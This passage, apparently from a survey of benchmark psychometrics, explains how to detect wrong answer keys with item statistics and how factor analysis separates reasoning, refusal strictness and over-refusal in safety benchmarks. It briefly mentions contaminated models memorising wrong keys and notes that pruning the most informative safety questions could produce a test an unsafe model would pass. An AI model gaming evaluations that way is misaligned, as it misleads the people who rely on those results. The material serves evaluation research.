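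One safeguard is to compute a question's discrimination using only scores on other questions in the same subject or task. A coding question that separates good coders from poor ones is worth keeping, even if it doesn't correlate with the mathematics questions. This method is less reliable for small contributed tasks, because a score on the other 19 questions of a 20-question task is imprecise. An expert should therefore read a flagged question before anyone removes it.

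Items that no longer separate models can also stay in the benchmark without counting towards a ranking. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* points out that covering a subject and separating models are different aims, and that expert effort spent on questions every model answers correctly serves only the first. Such questions are still useful evidence for a buyer who needs to know whether a model understands a particular regulation.

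## Detecting wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions

One question in GSM8K is how many reports Vince staples between 8:00 AM and 11:00 PM if he staples 30 every 15 minutes. The official answer is 360, which would be right if Vince stopped at 11:00 AM. The correct answer is 1,800. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six Qwen3 models this question 20 times each.

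| Model size, billions of parameters | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers marked correct, out of 20 | 6 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three largest models gave the answer 1,800 every time and scored zero. This is typical of a miskeyed item, where better models match the official answer less often above some level of ability. It shows up as a negative item–rest correlation, negative or near-zero discrimination, or a low upper asymptote in a 4PL model.

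An ambiguous question tends to produce a weaker version of the pattern. Strong models may split between two defensible answers, or most of them may choose the one the question's author didn't intend.

### The forced-ceiling test

Land and Bikel turned this pattern into a test and applied it to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice: GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. The other four, RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, are preference benchmarks. Each of their items shows two or more responses to a prompt, and the official answer is the response marked as best. Six of the 114 models in the panel were reward models, which are trained to score responses. No two models' answer patterns correlated at 0.8 or more.

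Land and Bikel first removed 137 items on which the panel's most common answer was invalid or tied, and 1,685 on which every model except the reward models gave the same answer. This left 19,164 items.

The next step was to estimate the models' abilities. Wrong keys would distort these estimates, so this fit used only the 16,300 items whose results correlated above 0.2 with the models' scores on the rest of the same subset. It set each item's floor at the chance rate and its ceiling at 1. Land and Bikel then held the abilities fixed and fitted every item twice, once with the ceiling *d* forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0:

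P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) when d = 1

P = c − c / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) when d = 0

Discrimination is positive in both fits, so the first curve rises from *c* to 1 and the second falls from *c* to 0. The test compares their log-likelihoods, ℓ, averaged over the models:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better, and the test flags the item.

Suppose five weak models have an ability of −1 and five strong ones have an ability of 1. Four of the weak models and one of the strong ones match the official answer. The best falling curve gives the two groups their observed rates of 80% and 20%, with an average log-likelihood of −0.50. A rising curve fits best when it is flat at 50%, with an average of −0.69. The difference, Δℓ, is 0.19. With ten models, this makes the answers about seven times as probable under the falling curve as under the rising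 one. If 114 independent models answered in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 3.5 billion.

Ranking items by their fitted ceiling would be simpler, but the ceiling barely separates the 12,357 of 19,164 items where it was above 0.999, or the 151 where it was below 0.001. The free fit can also miss the best solution. It gave one mislabelled item in RewardBench 2 a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, although a falling curve described the answers better.

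### Precision against simpler rankings

Land and Bikel compared several ways of ranking items from most to least suspicious. Average precision, in the last column, measures how well a method places mislabelled items ahead of correct ones over the whole ranking.

| Ranking method | Mislabelled in top 100 | Mislabelled in top 200 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling test | 98% | 95% | 0.843 |
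| Disagreement with the key among the ten best models | 89% | 91.5% | 0.761 |
| Low correlation with the rest of the subset | 98% | 88% | 0.694 |
| Low ceiling in the 4PL | 95% | 87% | 0.703 |
| Low discrimination in a plain 2PL | 95% | 72.5% | 0.642 |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80% | 73.5% | 0.533 |

Of the 200 items ranked most suspect by each method, 190 were mislabelled when ranked by the forced-ceiling test and 183 when ranked by disagreement among the ten best models. A maintainer with time to check only a few hundred questions would lose little by using disagreement, the simpler method. For the first 100 items, a plain correlation did as well as the forced-ceiling test. The test's advantage is clearer further down the list, where the evidence on each item is weaker.

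These figures exclude items classed as subjective in Land and Bikel's labels, meaning that more than one answer is defensible. A reviewer would see those items too, and if we count them as faults, 81% of the 874 flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. The test therefore flagged about 708 faulty items and missed roughly 550, or around four in ten of the total.

The test also needs a fairly large panel of models. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with smaller panels, dropping models evenly across the range of ability. The share of mislabelled items in the top 100 fell from 98% with 114 models to 97% with 57, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, counting disagreements did better, at 75%.

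### Where the errors came from

Land and Bikel read the flagged items by hand and found three recurring sources of error. The most common was a mechanical rule for choosing the official answer. RM-Bench's hard items pair a very concise response with a longer, formatted one that is supposed to contain a mistake, to see whether models prefer style to accuracy. In one item that asks for a program to find the common elements of two arrays, the official best response only restates the task in a sentence, while the rejected one contains a working program. The test flagged 32% of the items in RM-Bench's hard chat subset.

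Other errors came from older benchmarks. One GSM8K problem has two neighbours who each eat four apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The official answer is 150, and the multiple-choice version copied it. The correct answer, 240, isn't among the options. JudgeBench copied a wrong key from MMLU-Pro for a problem about the path of prey that a hawk drops. Both responses that models have to compare for this problem are wrong.

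The third source was questions without a single best answer. In one item from the multiple-choice version of MATH, two options differ only by a space. A JudgeBench item asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10, which is undefined in the real numbers, but the official answer extends the definition to complex numbers.

### How far to trust the reference labels

The 95% figure depends on labels that GPT-5.4 assigned. For each item, it read up to three strong models' arguments for the official answer and up to three for the leading alternative, then classed the item as mislabelled, correct, subjective or unsure. The forced-ceiling test is based on disagreement between strong models and the answer key, so it is not independent of these labels.

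Land and Bikel checked one form of this dependence by removing GPT-5.4 from the panel. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.999, and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. This shows that GPT-5.4's answers did not produce the result, but the other 113 models could still share its biases. If strong models generally prefer long, well-formatted responses, the panel would reject a short official answer and GPT-5.4 would agree. This is a particular concern for RM-Bench, which is designed to measure that preference.

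The published precision measures agreement with GPT-5.4, not with human experts, but a hand review gives some reassurance. Land and Bikel read every item with a Δℓ above 0.05, except those in GPQA, and confirmed many clear errors. They also found that GPT-5.4 sometimes marked an official answer as correct when "subjective" would have been fairer. These mistakes make the test look slightly worse than it is.

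For GPQA Diamond, Land and Bikel assumed that every official answer was correct, because only specialists could judge the questions. This assumption has little effect on the headline figure. The test flagged six of the 165 GPQA items and placed only one in the top 200, so precision there could change by at most about half a percentage point. But because of the assumption, the study can't show how well the test works on expert-level science questions.

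### Correlations between questions

Truong and colleagues had human experts check the items they flagged. Besides the item–total correlation, they computed two statistics from pairs of items. The tetrachoric correlation assumes that an answer is right when a hidden continuous score passes a threshold. It is the correlation between two items' hidden scores that would reproduce the number of models passing both items, only one or neither. Unlike the Pearson correlation, it can reach 1 even when one item is much harder than the other, but it becomes unstable when one of these counts is zero. The second statistic, item scalability, is the sum of an item's covariances with all the others, divided by the amount that chance would typically produce. If the 1PL holds, none of the three statistics should be negative, apart from sampling noise.

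On GSM8K, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid. All three statistics found these questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement between models, but each missed some that the others caught.

The team then used the average tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks: GSM8K, MedQA, OpenBookQA, ThaiExam, the safety benchmark AIR-Bench and four selections from MMLU. The panels had between 40 and 91 models. Reviewers included two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker, a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment and one of AIR-Bench's original authors. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had real faults, far above the 9% or so expected from the earlier labels for randomly chosen GSM8K questions.

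Some of the keys were plainly wrong. The key to one MMLU econometrics question defines a parsimonious model as one that "includes too many variables", the opposite of what the term means. Another question refers to "question 21", which is not given to the model. In ThaiExam, text-recognition software had confused the Thai numerals for seven and three, so the correct option was missing.

Other flags pointed to grading errors. One GSM8K question gives its prices in the form "$0.25", and the grader rejected "$7.00" because the key was "7". Repairing the grader and rescoring the old answers fixes this. A reviewer has to read the models' outputs as well as the question to find such errors.

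Truong and colleagues tested a language model as a first-pass reviewer. OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 of which were invalid, and flagged invalid ones with 98% precision. Nearly all of the faults were grading errors on school mathematics, which o1 handles well, so the result doesn't show that a model could review questions near the limit of its knowledge.

Precision also rose as the panel of models became larger and more varied. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and adding new ones every quarter.

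In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) proposed a statistic that doesn't assume a particular curve. For each pair of items, they find the non-decreasing function of one item's results that best predicts the other's, and calculate the share of variance it explains. They then give that share the same sign as the correlation between the two items. An item's score is the average of these values over all pairs that include it, and a low score suggests that the item may be flawed.

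The function can take many shapes with partial credit, but the published formula simplifies when answers are scored only as right or wrong. A positively correlated pair then contributes its squared correlation, and a negatively correlated pair contributes zero because the best non-decreasing function is flat. The new statistic should therefore often behave much like an ordinary correlation, and the results are consistent with this. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one.

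| Statistic | MMLU high school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R², the new statistic | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average correlation with each other item | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Item–rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| 2PL discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |
| 2PL difficulty | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

The new statistic was clearly better than the item–rest correlation only on high school mathematics. It had the best average rank among more than 100 statistics when Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 50 models and 200 items, which is closer to the size of many AI panels. However, some of the labels came from the review by Truong and colleagues, which used a correlation between items to choose the questions that experts read. Faults that produce no unusual correlation were therefore less likely to be labelled,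 so the comparison probably favours statistics of this type.

Hardy and colleagues warn that their statistic may flag too many items when a benchmark measures several abilities, and they suggest applying it to each topic separately. A contributor-built benchmark would usually need this precaution.

### Capability boundaries and reversals

Hu and colleagues estimated each item's capability boundary, the point at which models start to solve it. They ranked six models from least to most accurate on the whole benchmark, collected 20 answers per item from each, and fitted the closest sequence of success rates that never falls from one model to the next. The boundary is the point where the fitted rate has made half of its total rise. A sharp boundary means the item separates models on either side well.

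The method also tests whether the observed rates fall more than chance would explain. For the stapling question, the closest sequence that never falls is flat at 23%, the average over all six models. In simulations, chance produced rates this far from that sequence no more than about five times in a million. Hu and colleagues flagged items whose departure had at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, and repeated the analysis with three sets of models.

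| Benchmark | Flagged with Qwen3 | Flagged with Qwen2.5 | Flagged with mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| TriviaQA | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| PopQA | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

The percentages of flagged items are not the benchmarks' error rates, because the percentage for GSM8K ranged from 3.8% to 28.1% across columns even though the questions were the same. At this threshold, chance alone could flag up to 5% of sound items, a larger share than the method flagged on GSM8K or MATH with Qwen2.5.

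The GPQA figures probably reflect quirks of the models more than faults in the questions. The two smallest Qwen3 models scored 29% and 30% on GPQA, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A small model that happens to favour the right letter can choose it 20 times out of 20, while a larger model reasons its way to a wrong answer. Repeated runs reliably show that the smaller model does better on that item, but not that the item is flawed. With only six models, one such quirk can be enough to flag an item, whereas the forced-ceiling test pools 114 models and flagged only 4% of GPQA Diamond.

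Hu and colleagues still found real faults among the flagged questions. One MMLU question offers both "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", two names for the same fallacy, but its answer key accepts only the first. The key for a TriviaQA question gives Ghana as the largest cocoa producer, and the three largest Qwen3 models were marked wrong for answering Côte d'Ivoire.

### What the answers cannot settle

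When every model fails an item, the forced-ceiling test can't distinguish a wrong key from extreme difficulty, because both curves can predict almost no successes, which makes Δℓ about zero. Land and Bikel read the 27 items on which every model except the reward models had rejected the official answer. They judged 22 mislabelled, five subjective and none merely hard. But 26 of the 27 came from RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, where the task is to choose between finished responses. On a benchmark of research-level questions, many items that every model fails could be sound.

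A shared misconception can produce exactly the same response pattern as a wrong key. Suppose weak models guess among four options and are right 25% of the time, while strong models choose a tempting wrong option and are right 10% of the time. A miskeyed question could produce the same figures. Land and Bikel saw this pattern in the six flagged GPQA items, where weaker models answered almost at random and stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option. Recording which option each model chose doesn't distinguish the two cases, because strong models converge on one alternative in both. If later models choose the official answer, a misconception becomes the more likely explanation, unless they learned the answer from leaked data.

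Contamination can hide a wrong key. In the earlier example with ten models, four of the five weak models and one of the five strong ones matched the official answer. If three more strong models had memorised the wrong key, both groups would match it 80% of the time. The falling and rising curves would then fit equally well, and the item would pass the test.

Agreement with known wrong keys can be a sign of contamination. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the official answers that Land and Bikel's test had flagged on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmarks' labels, its developers may have tuned it towards the same benchmarks, or it may have learned the rule that produced the labels. Land and Bikel could not check because the training data isn't public.

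An item that only one model solves provides very little evidence about whether the item is flawed. Its item–rest correlation is z/√(n − 1), where *n* is the number of models and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the solver's score on the other items exceeds the panel's mean. With 20 models, the correlation is 0.46 if the solver is two standard deviations above the mean and −0.23 if it is one below. A solver below the mean may have specialist knowledge, have guessed luckily or have memorised the key, and the response matrix is not enough to tell which.

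When one model disagrees with the rest, sometimes that model is right and the answer key is wrong. Hu and colleagues describe a MATH problem whose correct answer is 6, but their software had mistakenly extracted 12, an intermediate step, as the key. Five of the six Qwen3 models answered 12 almost every time and got full or nearly full marks. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 6 all 20 times and scored zero. With only one answer per model, this would look like an easy question that one strong model happened to get wrong.

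### What experts do with a flag

A flag only helps an expert choose which questions to read first. The expert then works out the answer and decides whether to correct the key, accept a second answer, repair the grader, reword the question, remove it or leave it alone. The most useful materials for this are the question, the official answer, the most common alternative and a few models' reasons for choosing that alternative. Solving the question before reading those reasons helps, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer can persuade the expert.

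The reviewer also needs the right background. ThaiExam includes a question about a doctor who is hurrying to an emergency when the national anthem starts. People in Thailand are expected to stand still for the anthem. The official answer is to run by a route where nobody will see. The Thai reviewer recognised that this reflected a view of proper conduct more than a fact, which a translation alone might not have made clear. The audit of Humanity's Last Exam also relied on subject experts.

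Reviewers can estimate how many faults the statistic missed by also reading a random sample of unflagged questions. If they don't know which questions are flagged, they are less likely to find faults just because they expect them.

Deleting flagged questions without reading them would bias the benchmark towards the leading models. The statistics flag questions on which strong models do unexpectedly badly, so removing them raises strong models' scores whether or not the answer keys were wrong. Any sound questions among them may be the benchmark's only evidence of a mistake that the best models share.

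## Testing whether a score reflects one ability or several

Many statistics for finding faulty questions work best when all the questions measure one ability, which also makes a total score easier to interpret. Analysts can test whether the questions measure one ability or several by calculating the correlations between questions that a proposed set of abilities would produce and comparing them with the correlations in the data.

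### What a single factor implies

A factor is an unobserved variable that analysts infer from correlations among scores, and a task's loading is the correlation between its score and the factor. If the tasks share only one factor, the correlation between any two tasks' scores is the product of their loadings.

For example, suppose that two mathematics tasks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single factor, and two coding tasks have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6. The mathematics tasks should then correlate at 0.72 and the coding tasks at 0.42. If the coding tasks actually correlate at 0.70, the factor leaves a residual correlation of 0.28. Changing the loadings can't fix this, because under a single factor, every way of splitting the four tasks into two pairs gives the same product when the two pairs' correlations are multiplied. Here, pairing each mathematics task with a coding task gives 0.30,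 but pairing the mathematics tasks together and the coding tasks together gives 0.50. A second factor shared only by the coding tasks, with a loading of 0.53 on each, would account for the residual correlation.

For answers scored as right or wrong, factor analysis and multidimensional IRT are two ways of writing the same model. With one factor, a loading of λ gives a discrimination of about 1.7λ/√(1 − λ²), so a loading of 0.8 corresponds to a discrimination of about 2.3.

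For a collection of several benchmarks, or a benchmark made of several tasks, analysts usually consider some of these six structures:

| Structure | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| General factor | One ability affects every item |
| Independent factors | Each benchmark has its own ability, unrelated to the others |
| Correlated factors | Each benchmark has its own ability, and any two abilities may be correlated |
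| Hierarchical | Each benchmark has its own ability, and these correlate only because each depends on a general ability |
| Bifactor | Each item depends on a general ability and on a separate ability specific to its benchmark, all unrelated to one another |
| Correlated bifactor | As in the bifactor, but the specific abilities may be correlated with one another |

With six benchmarks, the correlated structure requires estimating 15 correlations between abilities, while the hierarchical structure derives all 15 from six loadings on the general ability. In the hierarchical structure, every item within a benchmark depends on general and specific ability in the same ratio. The bifactor structure lets that ratio differ from item to item, which seems more realistic when many authors wrote the items.

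### Counting factors and predicting scores

Parallel analysis is a common way to decide how many factors to keep. The analyst rescales the scores on *p* tasks so that each task has a variance of 1, then splits the total variance of *p* into uncorrelated components, ordered from largest to smallest. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue, so a component with an eigenvalue of 3 accounts for as much variance as three tasks. The analyst does the same with many tables of random numbers and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the random eigenvalues at the same rank.

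Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The main analysis used 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. If all pairs of *p* tasks have the same correlation *r*, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (*p* − 1)*r* and the others are all 1 − *r*. With 12 benchmarks and *r* = 0.79, the first component would therefore account for 81% of the variance. The observed share was 79.4%, so the dominant component is mostly a restatement of the high correlations.

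Parallel analysis kept only one factor, but a second is hard to detect this way when the first is so large. The first component left about 2.5 of the 12 units of variance unexplained. In random tables with 96 rows and 12 columns, the second eigenvalue is around 1.5, so a second component would have needed to explain about 60% of the remaining variance to be kept.

Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time, re-estimated the factors from the other 11 and used them to predict the hidden scores. On four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tool use, three factors predicted better than one, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). This gain is small relative to the scores' variance of 1. Two, four or five factors also predicted better than one. The result held for the linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but reversed for methods that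 use decision trees.

The four work benchmarks did not form their own factor, and the extra factors also helped predict the other eight benchmarks. These scores are therefore some evidence of further abilities, but not of one that matches the label "economic". A single index would be adequate for a rough ranking of these systems, but using more factors would predict particular scores slightly better.

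### Six structures on one leaderboard

Parallel analysis doesn't use any information about what the tasks are. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst states in advance which items depend on which factors, and software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. Two common measures of fit are RMSEA, the misfit for each degree of freedom, and CFI, which compares the structure with a baseline in which nothing correlates:

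CFI = 1 − (χ² − df)/(χ₀² − df₀)

Here χ² measures the structure's misfit, df is its degrees of freedom, and the zeros mark the baseline. By convention, an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95 indicate good fit.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared all six structures on data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They had about 88 million answers from 4,287 models on six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories). Fitting every item at once was impractical, so they drew a small set of items from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to them, and repeated this 400 times.

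They also refitted the structures after shuffling the items' benchmark labels. If a structure fits well because the benchmarks measure distinct abilities, shuffling should make its fit much worse. The last column gives the AUC, which measures how well each structure predicted held-out answers.

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | CFI with shuffled labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.090 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
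| General factor | 0.059 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | 0.054 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.054 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.043 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The independent structure clearly misrepresents the correlations, yet it predicts held-out answers as well as the other structures do. This is because a model's ability on MATH is enough to predict its answer to another MATH question, whether or not that ability is related to anything else. Held-out answers from the same benchmarks are therefore a weak test of whether a general factor exists.

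The low AUC of the correlated-factor model more likely comes from unstable estimation than from a false assumption. The independent and hierarchical structures both predict well, and both are special cases of the correlated one. The independent structure, for example, sets every correlation to zero.

Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model, which predicted well and fit better than the simpler structures. However, much of its advantage in fit comes from its flexibility. Its comparative fit index (CFI) is 0.083 higher than that of a single general factor, and it is still 0.037 higher when the benchmark labels are random. A correlated bifactor model with random labels fits better than an ordinary bifactor model with the correct ones. None of the structures reaches the conventional CFI threshold of 0.95, although psychometricians set that threshold using much smaller datasets.

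The bifactor fits also suggest which separate scores might be worth reporting. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated scores that isn't noise. It was 0.85 for general ability, 0.68 for the ability specific to IFEval and 0.62 for the one specific to MATH, but only 0.25 to 0.29 for the other four. The reliability of the MMLU-Pro factor was 0.69 in a model without a general factor and 0.29 in a model with one. More items would raise these figures. The same check is useful before interpreting subject scores, such as those for Humanity's Last Exam, as separate abilities.

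### Dependence that remains among the items

Hardy and colleagues tested local independence by estimating how much each structure's fit would improve if it allowed a residual correlation between a given pair of items. A positive estimate means the two items are more strongly correlated than the structure predicts, and a negative one means they are less so. Sizeable dependence remained under all six structures, which generally underestimated how closely items from different benchmarks were related.

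An omitted trait can produce this pattern even when no two items resemble each other. Suppose models differ in how reliably they put an answer in the required format, and this trait has a variance of 1. If two items each depend on it with a weight of 0.5, they have a leftover covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. A mathematics item and a story item could both depend on this trait, so sorting items by subject wouldn't remove the problem.

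The clearest overestimate was of the association between MuSR and IFEval. Models that used a chat template, which wraps a prompt in the layout of a conversation, had higher ability specific to IFEval and lower ability specific to MuSR. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may weaken looser kinds of reasoning. But the models may have reasoned equally well and scored worse on MuSR because the template changed the prompt's layout.

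### Who the contributors are

*AI Cartography* also divides the variation in benchmark scores among several sources, including "contributor", its term for the Hugging Face account that submitted a model to the leaderboard. These contributors did not write the questions, so the result does not show how much question authors affect a contributor-built benchmark. Measuring that would require grouping the items by author.

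| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor (the account that submitted the model) | 8.6% |
| Architecture (the family and generation of the base model) | 4.2% |
| Deployment (such as chat tuning, merging or reduced precision) | 1.9% |
| Combinations of these | 27.3% |
| Residual | 15.0% |

The benchmark share mostly reflects difficulty. The average item score was 0.49 on BIG-bench Hard and 0.12 on MATH, a difference that applies to all models and so doesn't affect their ranking. Excluding this difference raises the contributor share to about 15%. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the contributor share as the causal effect of particular people. An account's submissions may have training data, tuning methods and computing budgets in common, all of which can affect a model's actual ability.

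The team then ranked the models by general ability, using a fit that accounted for model size, deployment and contributor. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% kept its place. Some of that movement may come from the fit itself, which pulls each estimate towards the average for similar models and so could lower the rank of an unusually good small model.

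### Two dimensions in 16 benchmarks

Confirmatory analysis starts from the benchmark labels. An exploratory fit lets items load on any dimension, so it can show that a benchmark belongs with a different group from the one it was assigned to. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applied exploratory multidimensional IRT to 100 open-weight models' answers to more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six general reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks.

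The fit produced two main dimensions without using the benchmarks' labels, and repeating the analysis from scratch gave the same two. Ai2 named them general reasoning and safety. The table shows how some benchmark scores correlated with them.

| Benchmark | Usual purpose | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
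| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Safety | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The negative sign of the correlations on the safety axis is probably arbitrary, since a fitted axis can point either way. The sign doesn't affect the finding that HarmBench and the other tests of harmful requests lie at the same end.

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its scores correlate with reasoning and are almost unrelated to the safety axis. In many of its questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a model has to notice this instead of guessing from a stereotype. A model may therefore score badly because it reasons poorly. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent, and gives credit for not supplying it. Its scores have a strong negative correlation with reasoning because models that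 know more score worse.

Item-level estimates also showed differences between prompts in the same benchmark. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for excessive refusal. Results on the harmful prompts were associated with safety, while results on the harmless ones were associated with reasoning. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, were much less strongly associated with safety than the rest of the benchmark. In a contributor-built benchmark, the same method could show which tasks measure something other than what their contributors intended.

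BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. This improvement is useful, but it isn't evidence for two abilities, because the simpler method ignores differences in difficulty between questions. An IRT fit with one ability would also have accounted for those differences.

The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on randomly held-out items. This is plausible because those items have the same mix of content as the items in the average, so the average directly estimates performance on them. The fitted abilities are more useful for predicting individual answers or finding out what a benchmark rewards.

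Ai2 also used the fit to prune the benchmarks, keeping the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones while preserving a range of difficulty. With 10% of the questions, the results for each model's safety or reasoning were nearly the same as with all of them, and with 50% they were often even closer. These tests used the same benchmarks as the original fit, so pruned versions need checking on new models. Like deleting items with low discrimination, pruning can also narrow a benchmark, for example by discarding any BBQ questions that do measure bias. Ai2 adds that somebody could remove the most informative safety questions to create a test that an unsafe model would pass.

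All 100 models dated from March 2025 or earlier. Ai2 says that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Choosing six reasoning tests and ten safety tests made a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension quite likely. If the fit used all of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions, they made up about a third of the data and may have skewed the reasoning dimension towards that benchmark.

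### Three factors in safety tests and their names

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for factors within safety alone. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the resulting ability estimates for the 134 models with complete data. One factor accounted for 47% of the variance, two for 69% and three for 77%. CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. RMSEA was never low enough to indicate a close fit.

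The researchers settled on three factors, although the evidence for the third was mixed. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two. The researchers also fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the 5,055 items that varied across these models. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Predictions for models left out of the fit kept improving up to four dimensions, but by less with each one added. The safest conclusion is that these benchmarks measure at least two things.

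No statistic supplies a factor's name. The researchers chose names by looking at which benchmarks had high loadings:

| Name of factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

The name "refusal strictness" is convincing because abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both were lower in models more willing to answer harmless requests that look alarming. "Truthfulness" describes TruthfulQA well but not Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

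"Contextual harm" is more doubtful. It depends on two benchmarks whose abilities correlate at 0.58, and only Health-ORSC is designed to test harm in context. AdvBench tests ordinary refusal. They are also the only two benchmarks in the set that use string matching, which checks responses for particular words or phrases, so the factor might partly measure how models phrase their refusals. Rescoring both with a language model as judge would test this, since a factor that came from the scoring rule should weaken or disappear. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs".

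### Comparing the labels of 56 benchmarks

Studying many benchmarks makes it easier to separate scoring methods from concepts. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks for saturation or formatting problems. Convergent validity means that tests of the same concept agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different concepts agree less.

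Capability benchmarks passed only the first of these checks. Reasoning tests ranked the models similarly, but they agreed with knowledge tests about as much as with one another. Safety benchmarks often failed to agree even when they were meant to measure the same concept. Within bias, refusal and safety detection, correlations between benchmarks were often close to zero or negative.

The researchers then checked individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two 1PL models, one with a single shared ability and one with a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared their AUC on held-out answers. If separate abilities raise the AUC by close to zero, one ability is enough.

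| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating knowledge from reasoning helped no more than separating one reasoning test from another. The large gain in the last row could reflect a single factor with refusal at one end and over-refusal at the other, like the one Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, rather than two separate abilities. In a 1PL, higher ability raises the chance of success on every item, so a shared ability cannot describe models that do better on one benchmark because they do worse on the other.

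How closely two benchmarks agreed often depended more on their format than on the concept they tested. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the expected correlation between two benchmarks was 0.275 higher if they shared a score format and 0.138 higher if they shared a concept. The effect of concept disappeared when the comparison distinguished only between scoring by a language model and all other methods. One multiple-choice refusal test produced model rankings closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with written answers. Similarly, scores for race and gender bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks.

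Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlations differed by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BenchMIRT reached the same conclusion with a different method and set of benchmarks, which makes this one of the better-supported findings about an individual test. It matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model.

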